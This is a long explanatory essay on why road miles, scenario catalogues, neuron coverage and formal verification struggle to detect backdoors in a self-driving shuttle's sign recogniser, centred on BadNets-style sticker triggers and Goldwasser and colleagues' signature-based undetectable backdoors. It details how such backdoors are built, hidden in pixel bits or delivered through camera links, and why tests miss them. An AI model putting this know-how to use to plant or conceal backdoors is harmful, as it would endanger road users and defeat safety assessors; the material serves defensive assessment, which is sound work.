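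The worst prior in this case puts all its probability on three possibilities: both versions meet the goal, both are just over the limit, or A is almost perfect and B is just over the limit. The more miles A drives without a death, the more probable the third becomes relative to the other two. At 99% confidence, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires no further driving with B if A has covered about 93 million miles. But if A has covered more than about 14 billion, some driving with B becomes necessary again, which they call a "too good to be true" case.

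A malicious update would also replace a good version with a bad one. In the theorem, B has the same failure rate in testing as in service, so driving can gradually expose it, but a backdoor planted in the update would stay dormant during all 19 million miles. Those miles are needed to rule out accidental deterioration, and the assessor must still estimate the probability of a backdoor afresh for each update.

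A large operator with a fleet of 10,000 vehicles could cover 19 million miles in about three days, but those vehicles would be running an unproven model on public roads.

### Failure records that leave out detail

All these figures assume a record without failures. Real fleets do have failures, and the conservative method then requires many more miles. With one death on record and 90% prior confidence, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile. With a uniform prior, it would take only 1.15 billion.

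The detail recorded about each failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe and can err by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They compare an assessor who knows which kind of error occurred with one who knows only the number of errors. Both assessors use the worst prior consistent with their beliefs.

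The two assessors need exactly the same amount of evidence if there are no failures, but after a single failure the amounts can differ enormously. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. The assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the other assessor needs. Under weaker prior beliefs, the better-informed assessor can never regain it.

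A good monitor might make nearly all of its rare errors in one way. If a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. When a log records only "one failure" without its type, this evidence is lost, and a calculation that looks cautious is actually optimistic. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the log and keep the lowest confidence. Their results apply only between significant software updates.

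The same loss of detail would hide a backdoor, though their paper isn't about backdoors. The BadNets networks misread ordinary signs about equally often with and without a backdoor, so a simple count of misread signs would hardly change the 1.1% probability of a backdoor. On signs with a yellow square, the error rate was 98.7% with the backdoor and 18% without it. If these rates applied to the shuttle, one misread sign with a yellow square would raise the probability to about 6%, and three different signs with yellow squares misread in a row would raise it to about 65%. The operator could calculate this only if the shuttle had kept the images and somebody had noticed the squares.

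## Scenario coverage and neuron coverage

Much of a long road test repeats situations that the vehicle has already handled. Coverage testing reduces the repetition. Testers list the things that could make a difference and check that they have tried each one at least once. The list can describe the road, as a set of scenarios, or the inside of the recogniser, as a set of neurons, the small units whose values a network computes between the image and the answer. In both cases coverage is a fraction:

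coverage = listed items that the tests reached / all listed items

Full coverage says nothing about items that aren't on the list.

### Scenario catalogues

Engineers build a scenario catalogue from traffic law, crash records, recorded drives and their own analysis of what might go wrong. They usually start by describing a scenario in words, for example "the shuttle approaches a stop sign while a pedestrian waits to cross". Then they choose which parameters can vary and give each a range, often based on recorded traffic. Picking one value for each parameter produces a concrete scenario, which they can run in a simulator or on a test track.

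Suppose the stop-sign scenario has six parameters: the shuttle's speed, the angle of the sign, the pedestrian's distance from the kerb, the height of the sun, the rain, and the dirt on the sign. With ten values each, they give a million concrete scenarios. A single run covers the catalogue entry, and ten runs can cover every value of every parameter. It takes at least 100 runs to cover every pair of values, such as heavy rain with a low sun, and the full million to cover every combination. Anyone who reports "100% scenario coverage" in a safety case should therefore specify which of these they mean.

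None of the million scenarios has a yellow square on the sign. No traffic law, crash record or law of optics would have led the engineers to include one, so they weren't careless. They could add stickers as a parameter, but ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten positions already make 10,000 stickers, and that leaves out stickers with pictures, such as flowers. A dishonest employee at the supplier who has seen the catalogue can pick a trigger that isn't in it.

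Some simulators skip the camera and give the shuttle's driving software a ready-made list of nearby objects. The recogniser never runs in such a test, so the result provides no evidence about it.

Scenario testing is much better than waiting for foreseeable hazards to occur on the road. A wet sign with a low sun behind it may turn up once in months of driving, but a simulator can produce it in seconds.

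### Searching for near-failures

When each run is slow, testers can use a search that concentrates on the dangerous part of the range. They give every run a score, such as the smallest gap between the shuttle and the pedestrian. They keep the runs with the smallest gaps, vary their parameters slightly and repeat. One method of this kind, called splitting, also estimates the probability of a collision by writing it as a product:

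P(collision) = P(gap < 2 m) × P(gap < 1 m, given gap < 2 m) × … × P(collision, given gap < last limit)

If each of six factors is 0.1, the probability of a collision is one in a million. A thousand runs are enough for a fair estimate of each factor, so the whole estimate takes about 6,000 runs. Random testing would need three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

The search saves runs by using near-failures to choose where to look next, but a backdoor may not produce any. Suppose the recogniser is 99% confident about a clean stop sign, 98% confident when the sign has a blue square or a yellow circle on it, and 2% confident when it has a yellow square (all invented figures). The results for the blue square and the yellow circle give no sign that the search is close to the trigger. The product then has only one factor, the chance of drawing the exact trigger, and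 the search needs as many runs as random testing.

Random testing can be very poor at finding errors. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) picked a test image for each of ten small digit-reading networks and tried 100,000 random variations of it. They found a misread variation for only one network. Their guided method, which computes the small change needed to switch chosen neurons, was effective at finding such errors. It could use a connection between those neurons and the network's answer, a kind of clue that an abrupt trigger does not provide.

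Some backdoors are less abrupt. A network that learned its trigger from examples may respond weakly to similar patterns, and some scanning methods depend on this. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find.

### Coverage inside the network

In ordinary software, coverage usually means the share of lines or branches that ran during testing. It helps reviewers find logic bombs by showing which lines never ran. A neural network has no such branches to count. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose value exceeds a threshold, often zero, for at least one test input.

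*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares neuron coverage with several finer measures that followed. For k-multisection coverage, testers record each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training images, divide that range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts values above or below that range, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it.

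The most demanding measure is adapted from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which software engineers use in aviation. For a rule such as "brake if the shuttle is moving and there is a stop sign or a pedestrian", they must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. In their sign-sign version, two tests cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if both neurons switch on or off between the tests while no other neuron in the earlier layer switches. Other versions accept a large change in value instead of a switch.

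The table applies these definitions to two consecutive layers of 20 neurons each. The last column gives the smallest number of tests that could, in principle, reach 100% coverage.

| Measure | Items to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 20 neurons | 1 |
| Boundary coverage | 40 extremes | 2 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 400 pairs | 21 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 20,000 sections | 1,000 |
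| Every on-off pattern | 1,048,576 patterns | 1,048,576 |

One image that switches on all 20 neurons gives full neuron coverage. Two images also give full coverage if image A switches on only neurons 1 to 12 and image B switches on only neurons 9 to 20. These two images produce two of the 2²⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 0.0002% of them. Suppose a backdoor acts whenever neurons 3 and 18 are on together. They are on together in a quarter of all the patterns, but neither image triggers the backdoor because neuron 3 is on only in image A and neuron 18 only in image B.

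The million is an upper limit, since many of the patterns may never arise from a real image. But even testing every pattern would leave gaps, because a neuron can take many different values while it is on.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) proposed a measure that would have caught this backdoor. It counts on-off combinations of two neurons in the same layer, together with a neuron in the next layer. On three networks for reading digits, 550 generated images reached an average of 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% coverage under the new measure. An attacker could still evade this measure by making a backdoor depend on five neurons instead of two.

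### How well coverage predicts errors

High neuron coverage is often easy to get. Sun and colleagues took 25 random digit images, gave small random values to the pixels that were zero, and reached almost 100% coverage on all ten networks. Sekhon and Fleming needed only two images for LeNet-1, because most images activated all its neurons.

A neuron coverage figure is nearly meaningless without its threshold, which can affect the figure more than the tests do. Usman and colleagues ran the same 10,000 photographs through one image classifier and got 99% coverage with a threshold of 0.5 but 14% with a threshold of 0.75.

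A coverage measure that is easy to satisfy might still be useful if test sets with higher coverage contained more inputs that expose errors. Early evaluations seemed to show this because adding adversarial inputs to a test set raised its coverage, but it also made the test set larger. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 ordinary images, which gave 58.5% k-multisection coverage. Adding another 5,000 ordinary images raised coverage to 64.5%, while adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to 63.8%.

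They then compared test sets of equal size, each a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They used several methods of making adversarial inputs and nine pairings of a network with a dataset, including two networks that steer a car. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in only one of the 29 combinations of network and method, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five measures based on neurons, with at least a moderate correlation in five of the 29.

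Sign-sign coverage was too slow to compute for the main study, so Chen and colleagues tried it on one image classifier, with one kind of adversarial input and 200 test sets of 1,000 images. Test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). A safety case would need a positive correlation, though one classifier and one attack can't establish a general rule.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a measure of how much a network's internal values on the test inputs differ from those on its training data. This measure had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairings, but the correlation was fragile. For one network, changing a single setting cut it from 0.91 to 0.08.

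Deliberately raising coverage doesn't seem to help much either. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term to existing attack algorithms to favour inputs with higher neuron coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer defects and looked less natural, and the network's outputs on them were more skewed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related experiment by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-guided generator. Coverage increased without a corresponding improvement in the networks' quality.

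*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier studies found so many faults because their generators were already searching for adversarial inputs, not because of the high coverage they credited.

Neural Coverage, a newer measure published in 2023, drops thresholds and uses the variances and covariances of the neurons' values, so a wider spread gives a higher score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more inputs with values 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. Its inventors ignore any input that lowers the score, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so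 an assessor can't tell from it how much remains untested.

The latest evidence on language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested several coverage measures on models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than random noise did, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. The measures reflected variety better. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations and how many categories the inputs came from in 30. Checking variety is a legitimate use of coverage, since low coverage could show the shuttle's assessor that nearly all the test images contain the same kind of sign.

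### Coverage measured on a backdoored network

Nearly all this research concerns adversarial inputs, which exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Usman and colleagues also measured coverage on a backdoored network, which they said earlier evaluations had not done. They put a white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training digits to make the network read any digit with the square as a 7. The network classified 98.6% of ordinary test digits correctly. With the square added, it classified 10.4% correctly, roughly the share of digits that were 7s.

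The researchers then drew test sets of 1,000 ordinary digits and replaced up to 10% of them with digits that had the square. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was 100% before they added any triggered images, so it could not rise. Sign-sign coverage was 0% throughout, even when 100 of the images contained the trigger. Two ordinary images probably differ in too many neurons to satisfy its definition.

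Five finer settings did respond, including k-multisection and boundary coverage. At least one neuron went outside its normal range on about 65 images when the set included 100 triggered images, whereas no neuron did so on more than one image when the set contained only ordinary images. But Usman and colleagues plot each increase relative to the largest change in the same measure, so their chart does not show how large the increases were.

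The increases came only after someone who knew the trigger had added it to the test set. By then a tester could see the problem without measuring coverage, because accuracy had fallen from 98.5% to 89.6%. In principle, a test generator that looks for extreme neuron values might find such a trigger. Usman and colleagues did not try this, and the language-model results suggest that harmless noise would produce many false positives.

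### Neurons that stay silent

The best argument for neuron coverage is that it identifies neurons the tests never activate. A neuron that stays inactive through thousands of ordinary tests may respond only to a backdoor trigger. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their backdoored sign recogniser that activated only when the trigger was present. An assessor with white-box access can easily list the inactive neurons and ask the supplier what they are for. Usman and colleagues point out one such neuron in an example of their coverage tool's output and reasonably conclude that either the network didn't need it, in which case a developer could prune it, or the tests hadn't exercised it properly.

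Finding no silent neurons is weak reassurance, though. In the digit network with the white-square backdoor, every neuron switched on for some ordinary digit, and the backdoor shared its neurons with the normal task. Someone who controls the training can aim for this overlap.

Silent neurons are also common in networks that nobody has tampered with. Usman and colleagues tested a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway. About a third of its neurons stayed silent through all 7,386 test images.

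## Why no practical amount of testing finds a cryptographic trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one kind of backdoor, no practical test can find the trigger if the testers have only black-box access. A cleverer test would therefore fail just as test miles, scenarios and coverage measures do. The proof relies on digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update came from its manufacturer.

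### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a classifier that answers +1 or −1, such as "stop sign" or "no stop sign". It involves three procedures.

- Train is honest training. It takes examples from the data and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is dishonest training. It takes examples from the same data and returns a classifier g together with a secret backdoor key.
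- Activate takes an input x and the key. It returns an altered input that is close to x but gets the opposite answer from g.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell which kind of training produced the classifier in front of them. Suppose a test A ends by either flagging the classifier or clearing it. Goldwasser and colleagues require that, for every efficient test A,

|Pr(A flags h) − Pr(A flags g)| is negligible

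Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The attacker can therefore make detection impractical by choosing a longer key, which requires little extra computation.

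Black-box undetectability requires this only of tests with black-box access, and white-box undetectability also of tests with white-box access.

Measuring accuracy on held-out images is an efficient test, so g has to be about as accurate as h. The definition therefore excludes backdoors that noticeably lower accuracy, as the one in BadNets did on ordinary speed-limit signs.

### A secret checksum

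Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple construction. The attacker divides the input's values into n groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The altered network counts the non-negative values in each group. If all n counts match their assignments, it returns the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it returns the original network's answer.

Any particular input matches a randomly chosen list with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows the list can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value in each group.

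A tester who tries q inputs has at most a q × 2⁻ⁿ chance of hitting the trigger. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs does not raise this limit, because every output before the first hit matches the honest network's.

But anyone who reads the network can find the list, and a large enough collection of triggered inputs also reveals it. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature.

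### Signatures as triggers

In a signature scheme, the signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for a message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a given message. If the scheme is secure, nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing. A phone can therefore store its manufacturer's verification key openly, since a thief who reads it still can't sign a fake update.

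The backdoored classifier splits its input into three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit; and σ, a stretch that could hold a signature.

g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In an ordinary input, σ is just data, with practically no chance of being a valid signature. To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets y to get the desired answer, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

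The proof works by turning a successful tester into a forger. The classifiers g and h give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so a test can tell them apart only if it sometimes submits an input that has one. Suppose an efficient test did this reasonably often. Someone with only the verification key and the honest classifier could then forge a signature:

1. Run the test and answer each of its queries with h.
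2. Use the verification key to check each query for a valid signature.
3. Stop at the first query that contains one.

Up to that query, g would give the same answers as h, so the test proceeds exactly as it would on the backdoored classifier. The forger therefore gets a valid signature without the signing key. If the signature scheme is secure, this happens with only negligible probability, so no such test exists.

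The argument applies to any efficient method of choosing test inputs, including random images, coverage-guided generators, searches that adapt to each output, and methods that nobody has invented yet. Searching for near-failures doesn't help, because the classifier processes an almost correct signature like any other data.

The argument also holds if the testers have read the model and found the verification key. They would then know that the model had a backdoor, but they still could not produce an input that activated it.

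All this assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. According to Quanta Magazine, all cryptographic protocols rely on such functions.

### The scale of the search

The theorem describes what happens as keys get longer, so actual numbers must come from a particular scheme. According to NIST, breaking a system with S bits of security should take roughly 2^S basic operations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the common level of 128 bits.

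Suppose each guess at a trigger has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. A tester trying a trillion guesses a second would make about 3 × 10²¹ guesses in a century, with about a 10⁻¹⁷ chance that any of them succeeds. A fleet of 10,000 shuttles, each trying ten images a second, would need about 3 × 10²⁶ years for a 95% chance of finding one trigger.

In the earlier Bayesian example, clean miles did not change the odds that the shuttle was good rather than backdoored. If the backdoor responds only to signatures, practical black-box tests would not change those odds either, because their results would be almost equally likely with either kind of shuttle.

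Testing can still catch cruder backdoors. If the assessor had split the 1% starting probability equally between sticker triggers and signature triggers, a large trial with varied stickers that found no backdoor might remove most of the 0.5% assigned to stickers, but it would not reduce the 0.5% assigned to signatures.

### Why seeing a trigger does not help

Anyone who saw the yellow Post-it on the BadNets stop sign could attack other signs with the same kind of note. With a signature backdoor, seeing one triggered input doesn't let an observer make others. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

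The definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two people who lack the key. One has only the backdoored model, while the other can also ask the key holder to activate the backdoor on as many inputs as they like. Both try to find two inputs that are close together but get different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person has no real advantage, apart from reusing the triggered inputs they were given. The comparison is necessary because the honest network may have ordinary adversarial examples, which either person could find.

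In the proof, the first person imitates the second by generating a fresh pair of keys, putting the new verification key into a copy of the model, and making as many triggered inputs for that copy as they want. If the second person's method then finds a new pair of inputs without forging a signature, the pair must exploit a weakness in the honest network, so it also works on the original model.

This limits what the shuttle's operator can achieve by investigating an attack. Investigators who recover a triggered image can block it and prove that the recogniser misreads it, but they can't use it to generate many more and measure how the shuttle behaves in other situations. The attacker can also sell triggers one at a time. In the loan example, an applicant who bought an altered form could not work out how to alter a friend's.

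### An implementation on image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a backdoor of this kind for image classification. They placed a signature checker beside ResNet-18, a standard classifier, and hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where people can't see the change. They tested it on the public image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

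| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier, ordinary images | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Clean classifier, images with a hidden signature | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored classifier, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored classifier, signature in the right place | 0.80% | 1.03% |

The backdoor did not reduce the classifier's accuracy until it received a valid signature, and then the classifier got almost everything wrong. Ngo and colleagues report that a single wrong pixel kept the backdoor dormant.

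They used two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. Ed25519 signatures are 512 bits (64 bytes) long. *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) puts the scheme at around the 128-bit security level but notes that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break it. Dilithium2 is meant to withstand quantum computers, but its signatures are 2,420 bytes long and did not fit into the small CIFAR-10 images.

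One weakness of the implementation is its running time. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 took to classify the picture. A tester who timed the responses might notice this delay, which the theorem doesn't cover because its black-box definition counts only the classifier's answers. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel processing to reduce it.

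Ngo and colleagues' trigger also seems easier to copy than the one in the theorem. In the theorem, the signature covers the rest of the input, so it is useless on a different picture. Ngo and colleagues sign only a short text and the picture's correct label, so someone who obtained one triggered picture and worked out which pixels mattered could probably transfer them to another.

### What the attacker must control

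The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker is hard to see. Someone with the weights could inspect the checking circuit directly, as Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the theorem. A fixed architecture, as in the BadNets scenario, would rule out a separate checker.

A checker inside the network may be less obvious. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check certain signatures, so adding a checker need not make a deep recogniser any deeper. They could not prove that this hides the checker. Other constructions, which rely on different mathematics, do come with proofs that they are hidden. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for practical image classifiers. If the shuttle's supplier allows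 only black-box access, the assessor can't look inside the network for any checker, however obvious.

The attacker also needs more than influence over the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If a model trained on those labels responds correctly to new triggers, it has learned the rule, and anyone with as many labelled examples could repeat the training run and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't enter a model this way.

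Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs and 10,000 triggers for each secret rule. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With the easy rule, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. With the hard rule, their accuracy was 50% or 51%, no better than chance, although they had memorised most of their training examples.

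Kaneko's theorem is about recovering the rule, and someone who recovered a signature check still couldn't produce a valid signature. But ordinary training is very unlikely to learn such a check from examples, and Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor was put into the model some other way. So the likely attackers are people who can alter the training run, the weights or the software around the model. A data contributor can still plant a yellow-square backdoor. Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers, which the shuttle's assessor doesn't have.

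### From the image file to the street

Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit the raw image before the classifier receives it. If the attacker uses a sticker instead, the signature has to survive rain, glare, camera motion and image compression. If each of the 512 bits of an Ed25519 signature had an independent 99% chance of arriving intact, the whole signature would survive in only about 0.6% of frames. An occasional misreading would probably not affect a shuttle that combines many frames before classifying a sign.

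Goldwasser and colleagues mention error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a reader can repair damaged bits, as a way to make the trigger withstand noise. The square codes on parcels and train tickets already work this way, and ordinary cameras read them easily. A signature printed on a stop sign is therefore a conceivable trigger, although it would be more conspicuous than a few altered pixels and the recogniser would need a hidden code reader.

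The signature would have to cover something printed on the sticker itself, because the attacker could not sign the rest of the camera image, which changes with the light and the shuttle's position. Anyone could therefore photocopy the sticker and reuse it, but testers who had never seen one would still have to forge a signature to make their own.

An attacker who has broken into the link between camera and recogniser can deliver the signature exactly. The attacker could also paste an empty road over the stop sign, but the shuttle's recordings might reveal the substitution. If the attacker changed the lowest bits instead, the recordings would look normal, and an investigator might take the misreading for an ordinary error. The operator could disable this trigger by randomising the lowest bit of every pixel, which is similar to Choi and Wu's suggestion of overwriting the part of the input that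 holds the signature, but an attacker who expected this could hide the signature elsewhere.

An attacker would find it harder to deliver a signature through a camera, because the camera may not capture it exactly. A loan classifier or a language model receives exact numbers or text, so a signature typed into a form arrives with every character intact.

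## What formal verification of a neural network covers

Testing tries inputs one at a time. A formal verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and proves a statement about every input in a chosen set, including inputs that no practical search would find. Verification could therefore cover even a signature trigger, if someone can state the right property and the verifier can prove it.

### Local robustness

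The property that engineers most often verify is local robustness. They pick an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a distance ε, and ask the verifier to prove that

N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε

Here N(x) is the label the network gives to x. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, every value in the image may change by up to 2 at once. For an image with 12,000 values, that allows up to 5^12,000 different images, a number with more than 8,000 digits.

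The verifier covers every input in a given range by calculating bounds. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its score for "stop sign" exceeds its score for "speed limit" by 1.5 − a − b, and the verifier must prove that this margin stays above zero.

1. Simple intervals put a and b each between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This is inconclusive, because it allows for a and b both being 1, which can't happen.
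2. Linear bounds keep track of x. Since a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, their sum is at most 1. The margin is at least 0.5, which proves the property.
3. Splitting the range also works. When x is negative a is 0, and when x is positive b is 0, so even simple intervals give a margin of at least 0.5 in each half.

Real verifiers carry such bounds through the network layer by layer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting.

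A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Loose bounds can prevent a verifier from proving a true statement, but they don't make it unsound.

### Stickers and other images

A local certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Once the shuttle moves a metre closer to the sign, many values in its camera image will have changed by more than 2, so the certificate no longer applies.

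The verification doesn't cover a sticker either. A yellow square on a red sign might change the green value of each pixel it covers by 200. The engineers could raise ε to 200, but the set would then include images in which nobody could recognise a stop sign, and the network should not classify those as stop signs.

Proofs about the whole vehicle may not cover the recogniser at all. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mentions requirements for an unmanned aircraft that refer to the distance of an intruding aircraft but don't allow for the perception module getting that distance wrong. A proof that the shuttle brakes whenever its recogniser reports a stop sign likewise doesn't allow for the recogniser being wrong.

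### Stating that a network has no backdoor

Bensalem and colleagues list freedom from backdoors among the properties people want from a learned component, and note that many of these properties have no formal specification. The difficulty shows up as soon as one tries to write it down. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, formalises a backdoor with a patch as its trigger:

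there is a patch τ such that, for every image x, N(x with τ pasted over it) = the attacker's label

If the patch can be any size, every working sign recogniser has this "backdoor", because a picture of a speed limit sign can cover the whole image. The same is true if the trigger can differ from image to image, since some change will turn any picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed limit sign. The specification must therefore limit the trigger's size, shape, position or some other feature, and an attacker can choose a trigger outside those limits. The specification also can't express whether somebody planted the behaviour.

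Even with a suitable limit, ruling out a patch is harder than proving local robustness. A robustness proof covers all images near a given one, whereas ruling out a patch requires showing that every possible patch fails on at least one image. Wurm proves that, when each patch value comes from a finite list, this problem is one level above local robustness in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can always settle the question with a manageable number of calls to a robustness verifier. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

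### Ruling out small patches

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, verified the absence of one limited kind of backdoor. They used 51 networks that recognize handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the widest had three layers of 1,024. The trigger could be any 3-by-3-pixel patch anywhere in the image, as long as the patch and its position were the same on every image. There are about 5 × 10²¹ such patches at each of the 676 positions, too many to test individually.

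For each network and each target digit, the goal was to prove that no patch makes the network output that digit on all of 100 chosen images, excluding any that the network already misread or labelled as the target. The proof succeeded in 455 of 510 cases, or 89%.

This result does not rule out a backdoor that fails on some images. The yellow-square backdoor in BadNets worked on about 90% of stop signs. A trigger that works on each image with 90% probability has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of working on all 100, so the proof could easily succeed on a network with such a backdoor.

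Pham and Sun therefore added a statistical step. If some patch works on at least 90% of images, it works on every image in a random batch of five at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. At most 41% of batches can then have no patch that works on all five images. If the verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of the sampled batches have no such patch, that is evidence that no patch works on 90% of images. In one small network, this took 95 batches for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

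In tests on six of the small networks, the method's best setting ruled out a trigger with a 90% success rate for all ten digits in three networks and for nine digits in a fourth. For triggers with an 80% success rate, many runs reached their time limits of two or ten hours. In one honestly trained network, the method found two patches that worked at least 80% of the time, although nobody had planted them.

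They also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The attack worked well enough to study in 33 of them, and in all 33 their search recovered the exact white square used as the trigger. However, they had given the search only images on which the square worked.

For the shuttle, a verifier would have to allow for changes in a sticker's position and appearance in the image as the vehicle approaches. Pham and Sun say that a larger square can stand in for a trigger of unknown shape, but the bounds may then be too loose for the proof to succeed. They exclude triggers that vary freely from image to image, which include the signature triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues. A later proposal, *CBD* (2023), instead offers guarantees for a backdoor detector.

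### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition included 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The table lists four of its benchmarks and the average time limit per question in each.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Questions | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 8 minutes |
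| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Larger photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a tool can run out of time on any question. Still, a sign recogniser is now within the range that verifiers are built for, at least for local robustness. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many weights as VGGNet16.

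The tools are also becoming easier to build. A two-person team built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. For very large models, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in a network's structure, suggests proving properties of separate blocks and combining the results. However, it calls rigorous proof at this scale a "grand challenge".

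### Honest models that a certifier must reject

Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors also limit what a certifier can do for honest suppliers. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. No efficient test can tell the attacker's classifier g from an honest classifier h, even though every input to g has a nearby adversarial example.

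Now suppose C is an efficient certifier that accepts only robust classifiers.

1. C is sound, so it never accepts g.
2. C is also an efficient test, so its chances of accepting h and accepting g can differ only negligibly.
3. C therefore accepts h with negligible probability.

An efficient and sound certifier must reject almost all the honest classifiers, even though they are robust. If it regularly accepted them, anyone could use it to tell them apart from the backdoored ones. The same argument applies to a certifier that examines one image at a time, because the backdoored classifiers aren't robust around any image.

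The argument holds only if the backdoor is undetectable to someone with white-box access, because verifiers read the weights. The proof for the signature backdoor covers only black-box tests, and the proofs for white-box access apply to particular training methods. The attacker's changes must also fall within the distance the certifier checks. The argument does not rule out a slow certifier that searches exhaustively.

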